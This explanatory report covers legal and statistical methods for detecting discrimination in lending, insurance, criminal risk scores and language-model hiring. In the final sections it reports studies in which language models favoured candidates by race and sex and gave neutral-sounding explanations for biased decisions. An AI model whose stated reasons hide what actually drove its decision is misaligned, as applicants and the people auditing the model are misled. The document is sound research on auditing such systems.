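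New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the scores predict performance, so it covers only the first step of the 1978 guidelines. A job applicant who reads a published ratio of 75% can't tell whether it describes the payment-history rule or the postcode rule.

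Under interagency procedures from 2009, federal examiners who check banks for unequal treatment compare the files of similar applicants who got different results, concentrating on marginal cases. When there are enough loans for a regression, examiners typically control for the criteria in the lender's own policy. These controls suit a test for disparate treatment, but a test for disparate impact that used them would miss any disparity caused by the policy itself, such as one that arose because the policy counted postcode.

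### US law in late 2026

President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds without taking public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (Bains), a report that defends the doctrine. The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

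The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate-impact liability from its lending regulation. Two civil rights and community development groups sued in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29, according to a press release from their lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

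Employment law is harder for an administration to change, because in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. The plaintiff must first show that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer must then justify the practice as a business necessity. The plaintiff can respond by proposing an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

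The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, keeps these steps but reinterprets them. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they impose liability for effects alone, pushing employers to decide by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this violated Title VII.

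Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department lists aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal background checks among the practices employers may use on this basis. The standard in *Griggs* was stricter, because a requirement had to be "significantly related to successful job performance".

This in effect changes the control variables. In the earlier formula, β was the weight that a decision maker gave to a fact, and β\* was the weight that its purpose would justify. If an employer can justify almost any practice with a plausible reason, then β\* equals β for nearly every fact it uses. An analyst would then control for all those facts in the ordinary way, which would make the test for disparate impact hard to distinguish from the kitchen-sink test for disparate treatment. The Office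 of Legal Counsel more or less intends this, since it regards disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent.

The argument that liability encourages decisions by race has some force against the four-fifths ratio, because an employer can satisfy that ratio by setting different cutoffs for different groups. It is much weaker against a test that compares equally qualified people, because an employer can pass that test by dropping a criterion that does not predict performance. Bains adds that few AI systems discriminate by design, so a doctrine based on intent would not cover most of the harm they do.

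The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, called it a risk to employers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from the government's hiring regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, but federal agencies must still use job-related procedures.

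The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the accepted method of validating a test, but workers and state agencies could still sue. The National Law Review points out that employers might then need their validation records more than before, because courts may keep applying the old principles.

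### State and European rules

Some states and cities are moving the other way by requiring bias audits of hiring tools or enforcing their own disparate-impact standards. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. In December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state AI laws, a theory Bains considers far-fetched.

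European Union law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The word "necessary" makes this test stricter than the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, and leaves less room to control for whatever the decision maker used. The EU's AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, also requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. The Act does not specify a fairness metric, so a provider still has to decide whether to compare groups with nothing held constant, or to compare people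 who share chosen characteristics, the same outcome or the same risk.

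## Models trained without the protected attribute

Many lenders and insurers leave the protected attribute out of their models because the law forbids them to use it or they want to show that they don't. The model has an omitted variable, so the estimated effects of inputs correlated with group membership include part of the protected attribute's effect.

Suppose the true risk of default is

risk = 0.05 + 0.10 × low income + 0.06 × B

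where B equals 1 for applicants from group B. Half of all applicants have low incomes. Group B makes up 75% of the low-income applicants and 25% of the others. A model trained on income alone gives low income a coefficient of

0.10 + 0.06 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.13

This is the formula for a missing control, applied to a model that predicts defaults rather than to a test of past decisions. Ten of the 13 points reflect income itself. The other three arise because a low-income applicant probably belongs to group B. A low-income applicant from group A has a true risk of 15%, but the model's estimate is 19.5%.

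An ordinary accuracy check won't reveal the problem, because low-income applicants as a whole default 19.5% of the time, so the model makes the best predictions possible from income alone.

In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) describe the same effect in insurance, where it goes by the name of proxy discrimination. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of insuring someone with recorded facts x who belongs to group d. A model without the group label gives the price

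μ(x) = sum over groups of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

where P(d | x) is the probability that someone with those facts belongs to group d. Leaving the group out therefore amounts to guessing it from everything else, even if the insurer holds no data on it and never meant to guess.

An insurer could also drop every input that is correlated with the group. It would lose little by dropping an input such as native language, which may indicate a customer's race but is almost useless for predicting claims. Dropping diabetes would remove useful information, because diabetes predicts health costs directly, though it may also be more common in some ethnic groups.

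### Training with the attribute, then predicting without it

The usual remedy keeps such inputs and corrects their weights. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes proxy effects but keeps predictive accuracy that an outright ban on contentious variables, such as zip codes and credit scores, would lose. Lindholm and colleagues call the procedure essentially the same as their own. The analyst first trains the model with the group label, so that low income gets its proper coefficient of 0.10. To make predictions, the analyst then averages over the groups, with the same weights for everybody:

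h(x) = sum over groups of μ(x, d) × P\*(d)

This formula is the same as the previous one, except that the weights P\*(d) no longer depend on x. The simplest choice is each group's share of the population, which is one half in the lending example.

| Income | True risk, A | True risk, B | Prediction, group left out | Prediction, group averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5% | 11% | 6.5% | 8% |
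| Low | 15% | 21% | 19.5% | 18% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points | 13 points | 10 points |

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data, in which women make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. They report claims per 100 policies.

| | Women | Men | Sex left out | Sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 24.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
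| Non-smokers | 21.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

When sex is left out of the model, smoking appears to add 5.3 claims per 100 policies. Most of that increase is due to the difference between women and men. In the averaged prices, the estimated effect of smoking is 1.6 claims per 100.

The weights matter here because smoking makes more difference to women's claims than to men's. The surcharge for smoking would be 2.7 claims per 100 policies if the insurer priced everyone as a woman, and 0.7 if it priced everyone as a man. The weights also affect total income. If they matched the population, which is 44.8% women, the insurer would collect enough to cover 110.77 of the 112 claims. Raising the weight on women to 48.3% closes the gap.

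Correcting the weights can also increase a surcharge. If women smoked less than men but still claimed more, a model without sex would understate the risk of smoking, and averaging would raise the price for smokers.

The method fails when a value of a variable occurs in only one group. If one of the recorded levels of education is "girls college degree", nobody can estimate the cost of insuring a man with that degree. An insurer could price everyone as a woman, unless the records also include boys' college degrees. In that case, it would have to drop the education variable or assume that sex has the same effect at every level of education.

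*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) changes the probabilities used to calculate the price until the price is no longer sensitive to the protected traits.

### Train, then mask

*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) presents a version for yes-or-no predictions called "train then mask". The analyst trains the most accurate classifier available on all the features, including the protected one. The analyst then sets the protected feature to the same value for everyone and chooses the cutoff that gives the most accurate decisions on separate data.

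Ghili and colleagues detect proxying by looking at how a model ranks people within the same group. Suppose low income adds 10 points to the risk of default and a missed payment adds 12, and missed payments are equally common in both groups and at both levels of income. If one applicant from group A has a low income and another has missed a payment, the second is the greater risk. A model trained without the group label gives low income 13 points, so it wrongly ranks the first applicant as riskier. Ghili and colleagues call such a reversal latent discrimination.

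They prove that masking never causes a reversal if the classifier is separable, meaning that the other features combine into one score that ranks people the same way in every group. Linear and logistic models are separable. The table shows their results from using a linear classifier to predict which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000.

| Model | Accuracy | Men predicted to earn over $50,000 | Women predicted to | Pairs reversed |
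|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with sex | 82.5% | 24.8% | 7.8% | – |
| Sex left out | 82.4% | 24.3% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Sex masked after training | 82.3% | 18.8% | 9.6% | 0% |

Leaving sex out hardly changed the gap between men and women, because the other features were proxies for it. Masking cut the gap from 16.3 points to 9.2. The zero in the last column follows from the proof, so the smaller gap is more informative. The loss of accuracy is slightly larger than it looks, because a model that predicts nobody earns over $50,000 is right 75.6% of the time.

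Results were weaker for neural networks, which are not separable. On the same data, a network trained without the sex variable reversed 8.3% of pairs, and masking reduced this only to 5.8%. If a feature raises the chance of a good outcome in one group and lowers it in the other, no single ranking can be right for both groups.

### Networks that can see the attribute

With images, there is often no field to leave out. A network trained on brain scans can work out a person's sex, and if men in the data misuse alcohol more often, it may give a higher score to any scan that looks male. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a network trained on images alone ends up with

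effect of the image + expected effect of the omitted variable, given the image

provided that the two effects simply add up. This is the lending formula with a scan in place of income.

Adding the omitted variable and training everything together does not reliably solve the problem, because a large network is so flexible that it can still absorb the variable's effect. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead train the network on the images first. Then, using different people's scans, they refit only the last layer, which adds up the features the earlier layers extract, with the omitted variable as a control. To make predictions, they average over the control's values, as in insurance.

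A common alternative is to remove from the predictions anything correlated with the protected attribute. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that this usually leaves some of the bias. In the lending example, an analyst could subtract each group's average prediction from the predictions of the model trained on income alone. The groups would then have equal averages, but two people from the same group with different incomes would still differ by 13 points instead of 10. The subtraction would also remove the part of the gap between the groups that comes from income itself.

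They tested their method on brain scans from UK Biobank, a British health study, with heavy drinking as the outcome. They resampled the training data so that age was linked to drinking, but kept the two unrelated in the test data. Without a control for age, the network's AUC (the probability that it scores a random heavy drinker above a random other person, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Refitting the last layer with age recovered most of the loss, while methods that removed the correlation after training recovered little.

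The researchers created this link between age and drinking, so the result doesn't show how common such bias is in real networks. The method also fails if the scan reveals the omitted variable perfectly, because the data then can't be used to separate the scan's own effect from that variable's.

### Measuring proxy discrimination

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, measure how far a set of prices is from the nearest set without proxy discrimination. For prices π(x), the measure is

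PD = smallest average of [π(x) − c − sum of v(d) × μ(x, d)]² / variance of π(x)

The analyst chooses the constant c and the weights v(d) that minimize the numerator. The weights must be the same for everyone, be nonnegative and sum to at most 1. PD ranges from 0 to 1, and an auditor can calculate it without knowing how the insurer set its prices.

In the lending example, the predictions of the model without the group label differ by 13 points between income levels, and the nearest acceptable predictions differ by 10 points. The remaining three points give a PD of (3/13)², or about 5%.

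The 2026 study applied the measure to a real car insurance portfolio with 41,608 claims. The insurer had recorded each customer's ethnicity but had not used it for pricing. One ethnic group made about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 for the other four groups.

| Prices | PD | Share of price variation between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity used | 0.92% | 8.9% |
| Ethnicity left out | 0.28% | 6.4% |
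| Ethnicity averaged out | 0 | 5.3% |

A PD of 0.28% is small across the whole portfolio, but the effect was concentrated among drivers aged about 20 in the group with the most claims. Removing proxy discrimination left most of the difference in average prices (last column), because the groups also differ in other facts that predict claims. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, call proxy discrimination "qualitatively different" from the group fairness that other metrics measure.

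PD can also be zero when a model has omitted-variable bias. If group B's share were 0.5 lower among low-income applicants instead of higher, the income coefficient would be 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07. PD would still be zero, because it is zero for any price that responds less to income than the true risk does. Its designers reason that charging everyone the same price discriminates against nobody, so a price that varies less than the risk should be acceptable too.

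A simpler measure is the change in an input's coefficient when the analyst adds the protected attribute. For income, this is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03, or 23% of the original coefficient. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) takes this test from Pope and Sydnor and from a draft Colorado regulation. It flags an input if the change is statistically significant and larger than 10%.

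They tried it on car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. The usual calculation treats the two coefficients as independent, although both come from the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty about the difference. It flagged none of the companies, whereas a corrected formula flagged 16. (The paper is inconsistent about how many changes were statistically significant, giving 34 in some places and implying 17 in another.)

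However, Huang and Hooker ran these regressions on prices instead of claims, which changes what they detect. If a lender's score depends only on income, adding the group label leaves income's coefficient at 0.13, even though the model has the bias. An analyst would have to run both regressions on actual defaults to find the bias. If the coefficient does change in a regression of prices, that suggests the price also depends on variables that are missing from the regression and correlated with race.

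### What the remedy costs

Averaging out the group makes predictions wrong for each group as a whole.

| Average risk of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 7.5% | 18.5% |
| Predicted, group left out | 9.75% | 16.25% |
| Predicted, group averaged out | 10.5% | 15.5% |

The model that leaves the group out is off by 2.25 points for each group, and the corrected model is off by 3. Ghili and colleagues concede that no method of preventing proxying, including theirs, preserves calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates.

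A lender that relied on the remedy's scores would also show a disparity in a risk-adjusted regression. Of two applicants with the same true risk, the one from group A now gets a score 6 points higher than the one from group B, so the lender would be stricter with group A. In insurance, the remedy makes the low-risk group subsidize the high-risk group, and Lindholm and colleagues warn that customers who pay too much may leave.

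If the recorded outcomes are biased, the remedy works only for errors tied directly to the group. Suppose group B's extra 6 points exist only because the lender was quicker to record that group's late payments as defaults. Training with the group label isolates those points, and averaging spreads them evenly over everyone. In a similar example from Ghili and colleagues, a college admits three of four protected applicants and two of four others, yet rejects a protected applicant whose record is identical to that of someone it admits. Forcing equal admission rates would hurt the protected group further, while masking removes the penalty.

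But suppose the lender was quicker to record defaults in poor neighborhoods, and this accounts for 6 of the 10 points attached to low income. Including the group in training would not remove those 6 points, so low-income applicants, three quarters of whom belong to group B, would keep all 10. Lindholm and colleagues state that their price is not meant to correct past or present injustices.

The remedy also requires data on the protected attribute, which many firms don't have, and guessing it from names and addresses only partly works. If the guesses were right for a random 80% of applicants, the income coefficient would fall from 0.13 to about 0.12, removing less than a third of the excess. An insurer may need accurate labels for only some of its customers, and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to labels altered to protect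 privacy. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest that the law could require firms to collect the data and use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

Whether a firm may use group labels for training is a separate legal question. Defenders of the practice can point out that two applicants with identical files get the same score, whatever their group. But the labels helped determine the model's weights, and a strict ban on using race would cover training as well as prediction.

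### The case for using the attribute in predictions

Some researchers would keep the attribute in the predictions too, and their best examples are medical. Suppose doctors screen patients for diabetes if their risk is above 1.5%, the cutoff in the screening study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. Among patients of a certain age and weight, 10% are Asian and have a 3% risk, and 90% are White and have a 1.2% risk. A model that ignores race gives all of them a risk of about 1.4%, so doctors screen nobody, including the Asian patients, whose risk is twice the cutoff. Averaging the predictions over race with the same shares also gives 1.4%. Only a model that uses race in its predictions identifies the patients who need the test.

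Leaving out a protected attribute matters more when the attribute adds more to the model's other inputs. In Ghili and colleagues' data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a linear model that used race predicted reoffending with 76.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.5% when race was left out and to 76.6% when it was masked. The case for using sex is stronger, because a score without it can overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

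Making a model more accurate can hurt a disadvantaged group. In the personal loans that Coots and colleagues audited, the model without race and gender overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black applicants' risk. Adding both attributes would therefore help women but make it harder for Black applicants to get loans. Anyone who would add gender but not race needs a reason other than accuracy, such as lenders' history of refusing Black customers.

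The protected attribute may itself stand in for something the lender hasn't recorded. Suppose group B's extra 6 points are entirely due to lower savings. Once the lender records savings, the group label adds nothing to the predictions, and proxy discrimination is zero by Lindholm and colleagues' measure. But the predicted gap between the groups grows from 5 points under the averaged model to the full 11, because the model can now use savings, a permitted input, to predict the extra 6. Neither training method determines whether the lender should be allowed to count savings in full.

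## Auditing a model from its inputs and outputs

How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With full access, the auditor can enter any file and read the resulting decision. Outsiders often have only the scores that real people received and public records about those people. Anyone can query most language models, but signs of the protected attribute are then scattered through ordinary prose rather than recorded in a separate field.

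### Changing an attribute and running the model again

With full access, the auditor can test for disparate treatment by swapping the group label in every file and counting the decisions that change. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the count is exact for those files.

A model that never receives the group label always passes a test that swaps the label and checks whether the output changes. If the lender that looked only at postcode turned its rule into a program, the program would pass this test and still produce the lender's unjustified 20-point gap.

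The auditor learns more by swapping the postcode. Changing an applicant's postcode from the south to the north raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. This difference is β, the weight the lender gives to the postcode, and the auditor can measure it without running a regression. The auditor still needs outcome records to find β\*, the weight the postcode should have.

Swapping the attribute can also count against a model that uses it to be more accurate. If a model correctly gives women lower risk scores than men with similar criminal records, changing "female" to "male" in a woman's file raises her score. The model then fails the test, while a less accurate model that ignores sex passes.

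*Testing discrimination in practice* describes an alternative that doesn't require invented files. A journal editor could randomly choose, for each paper, whether reviewers see the authors' names, then compare acceptance rates for men and women under each system. For a model, the auditor can run the real applications once with the attribute and once without it, then see how much the gap between groups changes. The auditor uses group membership only to sort the results, so nobody has to imagine the same person with a different race.

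Some newer tests examine how a model reaches its decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) uses Shapley values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the separate inputs, and checks whether a second model can predict people's groups from these contributions. This can expose a model whose approval rates are equal because it favors a group on one input and penalizes it on another. But the test is so strict that the lender that looked only at payment history would fail it, because bad histories lower more scores in group B.

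### What public records could show about COMPAS

Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that owns the COMPAS risk score for defendants, kept the full calculation secret. The outline it published for the violence score has no term for race, so a test that changed only a defendant's recorded race would probably have found no difference in scores, even if outsiders could have run it.

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They matched people to court records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

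ProPublica's main regression, published in 2016, modeled whether each of 6,172 defendants received a medium or high COMPAS score rather than a low one. It controlled for sex, age in three bands, the number of prior offenses, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, an odds ratio of 1.61.

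ProPublica reported this as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get a higher score, but that figure applies to one kind of defendant. The coefficients imply that a White man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offenses and no new arrest, had about an 18% chance of a medium or high score. A Black man with the same record had a 26% chance, 1.45 times as high. If the White defendant's chance was 50%, the same coefficient gives the Black defendant a 62% chance, only 1.23 times as high.

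The regression also suggests that a score can overstate women's risk when it does not adjust for sex. Women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get a higher score, yet 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

ProPublica's better-known result was a comparison of error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received medium or high scores. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had received low scores.

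### The reply from criminologists

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed the data for 5,278 Black and White defendants, using regression to predict new arrests instead of scores. Among people of the same age and sex, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. (The resemblance to ProPublica's 45% is a coincidence.) Adding the COMPAS score to the regression reduced this ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant.

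| COMPAS category | White: arrested again | Black: arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All | 39% | 52% |

A given score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for White and Black defendants. The score also ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.69 for White defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Both sides' figures can be right, because Flores and colleagues compared outcomes among people with the same score, while ProPublica compared scores among people with the same outcome.

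Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had used later arrests to predict a score that came before them. This ordering matters little, because the regression can describe how scores differ among people who later behaved alike, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull do. A more serious problem is that a new arrest is a noisy measure of risk, which probably made the race coefficient overstate the racial gap in scores at equal risk. The control for prior offenses may have had the opposite effect. If police arrested Black residents more readily, their longer records would partly reflect policing, and controlling for those records would hide some of the disparity.

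Another criticism was that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false-positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. The gap shrank from 20 points to 9, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from about two to nearly three.

Their own test has limits too. It would not detect a score that ignored useful information, or label bias in the arrests themselves.

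### Age and the missing questionnaire

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from its scores. According to the company, only age and age at first arrest could lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history and the lowest-risk answer to every question. That score should show what age alone contributes. If the published formula were right, these lowest scores would fall along a straight line when plotted against age.

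The line was steeper at younger ages. Each additional year lowered the raw general score, before its conversion to a scale of 1 to 10, by 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. An additional year changed the violence score about eight times as much below age 22 as above 48. The method needs no data on the missing inputs, but it assumes that someone with the safest possible answers exists at most ages. The researchers could check this for criminal history but not for the survey questions.

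Age matters to the dispute because the median Black defendant was 27 and the median White defendant 33. Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect. ProPublica's published regression instead used three age bands, a different flaw with a similar result. Suppose that within the band from 25 to 45, Black defendants averaged 28 and White defendants 32. By Rudin and colleagues' estimate, age alone would raise the Black defendants' raw scores by about 0.22 points, and the regression would attribute this to race. Controlling for exact age with a flexible curve fixes this problem of coarse categories.

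Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the general score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely improved the predictions. In a linear model, for example, the typical error fell from 0.572 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are known.

But a gap between groups can matter even when prediction improves only slightly. If the sample were half Black and half White, and race were unrelated to the other inputs, a difference of about 0.2 points between the groups would reduce the error by that much. For a young defendant, an age difference of nearly four years has the same effect.

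Auditors also cannot tell from these data where such a difference comes from. The general score draws on 26 questionnaire items, but public records supplied only the four on criminal history, not the 12 on work and education or the 10 on drug use. One of the missing items asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If Black defendants answer such questions differently, in ways that raise their scores, a regression that omits those answers will attribute the effect to race. That is omitted-variable bias in a test for disparate treatment, but an auditor testing for disparate impact has to ask whether the answers predict crime well enough to justify their weight in the score.

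The criminal records were also an incomplete variable. The 2018 analysis found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history. Northpointe replied that its inputs count arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) repeated the analysis with arrests and found a somewhat clearer relationship. Northpointe also described its published formula as informal, and the researchers took its reply to mean that the company may indeed transform age.

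Errors can also enter the scores. If clerks or defendants get 1% of the 137 questionnaire items wrong, and the errors are independent, about three quarters of questionnaires will contain at least one error. Rudin and colleagues found people who had the lowest violence score despite dozens of prior charges, some of them violent. They could not determine whether these scores were mistakes.

They also tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false-positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS. Age differences can therefore produce much of the disparity in error rates even when the rule doesn't use race. This doesn't settle whether the disparity is justified, because any policy aimed at young people in this county disproportionately affects Black defendants.

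Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the scores are equally accurate for both groups, but ProPublica stands by its findings. A regression with exact ages and all the questionnaire answers could narrow the disagreement about the race coefficient, but it would not settle whether employment and education should count, or whether equal accuracy matters more than equal error rates.

### Swapping names in job applications

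*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* repeated the résumé experiment with language models as the employers. It used 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of invented candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The model answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap in interview rates. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, gives the 2.12-point gap.

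Nine of the 13 later models significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these differences were no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points, while most later models favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

These averages understate how often names changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favor of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3.0 points. Some of the differences may be noise, since models can give different answers to the same request. An auditor can separate noise from the effect of names by sending some applications twice with the same name.

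For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and titles. They also replaced the college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed details such as a mention of a husband. Eight language models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher ratings than White ones. The racial differences were smaller for the two models from the French company Mistral.

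The raw ratings of the real applicants would have been a poor test for discrimination, because the result depended on the cutoff. If the district had interviewed only people whom GPT-3.5 gave a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have done better than White applicants. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants would have done better, and with a cutoff of 3, the groups were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, and they could also reflect real differences between the applicants, an explanation that the name swap rules out.

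Gaebler and colleagues also tried the blinding test, removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues. This changed the gaps between real groups very little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained, such as the jobs people had held and how they spoke. The researchers therefore call the name swap a conservative measure of disparate impact. A model that receives no names will pass this test, just as a model without the group label passes the label swap, but it may still mark people down for other signs of their group.

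### What else a name signals

A name also suggests social class, age and sometimes a foreign birthplace, so changing it changes more than one thing. If a model responds to both race and class, the gap between two lists of names is

gap = effect of the race signal + effect of the class signal × difference in class signal between the lists

Suppose a model ignores race but selects candidates 4 percentage points less often if their names suggest a poor background. If 60% of the Black names and 10% of the White names on the auditor's list suggest a poor background, the test will show a 2-point gap by race. This follows from the omitted-variable formula, which multiplies the 4-point effect by the 50-point difference between the two groups of names. Assigning the names to résumés at random does not remove the gap, because the class signal is part of the name.

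To separate race from class, an auditor can balance the lists of names by class associations, or state the candidate's background elsewhere in the file. Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion, so age needs the same treatment. Someone who thinks assumptions about class are part of how people perceive race would leave the lists unbalanced and count the full 2 points. The auditor's choice doesn't change the effect on a job seeker with the name.

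The choice of names also limits how precise the test can be. Gaebler and colleagues chose 20 names for each combination of race and sex from North Carolina's voter file, taking those that most strongly indicated the group. Suppose that in some test, individual names within a group shift the selection rate by a standard deviation of 2 points. Two lists of 20 names would then differ by chance with a standard error of

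2 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.6 points

Using more names would reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of names, but using more résumés would not. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* calculated its uncertainty by posting, and Gaebler and colleagues calculated theirs by applicant. Neither method covers variation between names. The smaller gaps in the 2026 audit, of about half a point, could therefore come from a few names, but the gaps of 2 or 3 points are harder to explain this way.

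### Realistic context can change the verdict

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple hiring test in which the models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. They then made the test more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, even with the same warnings against discrimination. The differences consistently favored Black over White candidates and women over men, in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

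Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias, because biased decisions came with neutral-sounding reasons. The researchers still found a gap when they removed names and added a line about belonging to a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly White.

The college on a résumé may signal prestige as well as race. The best evidence that race mattered comes from a remedy that Karvonen and Marks propose. They compared a model's internal activity on texts about Black and White people to find a direction that represents race. While the model assessed résumés, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, much as masking gives everyone the same value of a protected feature. Gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, including those caused by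 colleges. An auditor needs access to the model's internals to do this.

Gaebler and colleagues found more stable results. With GPT-3.5, the general pattern held when they reworded the instructions in four ways, removed the interviews, added a reminder of federal discrimination guidelines, or switched to a mostly White district in West Virginia. Their original test was already realistic, with full applications for an actual job. Both studies found that warning a model against discrimination does not reliably prevent it.

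*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reached the same conclusion in a Japanese setting. Five models favored women. Telling them to disregard gender did not reduce the effect, but deleting the name removed nearly all of it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés designed for Singapore and found that deleting names was not enough to eliminate bias. The models inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies, and résumés suggesting Chinese or White men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women.

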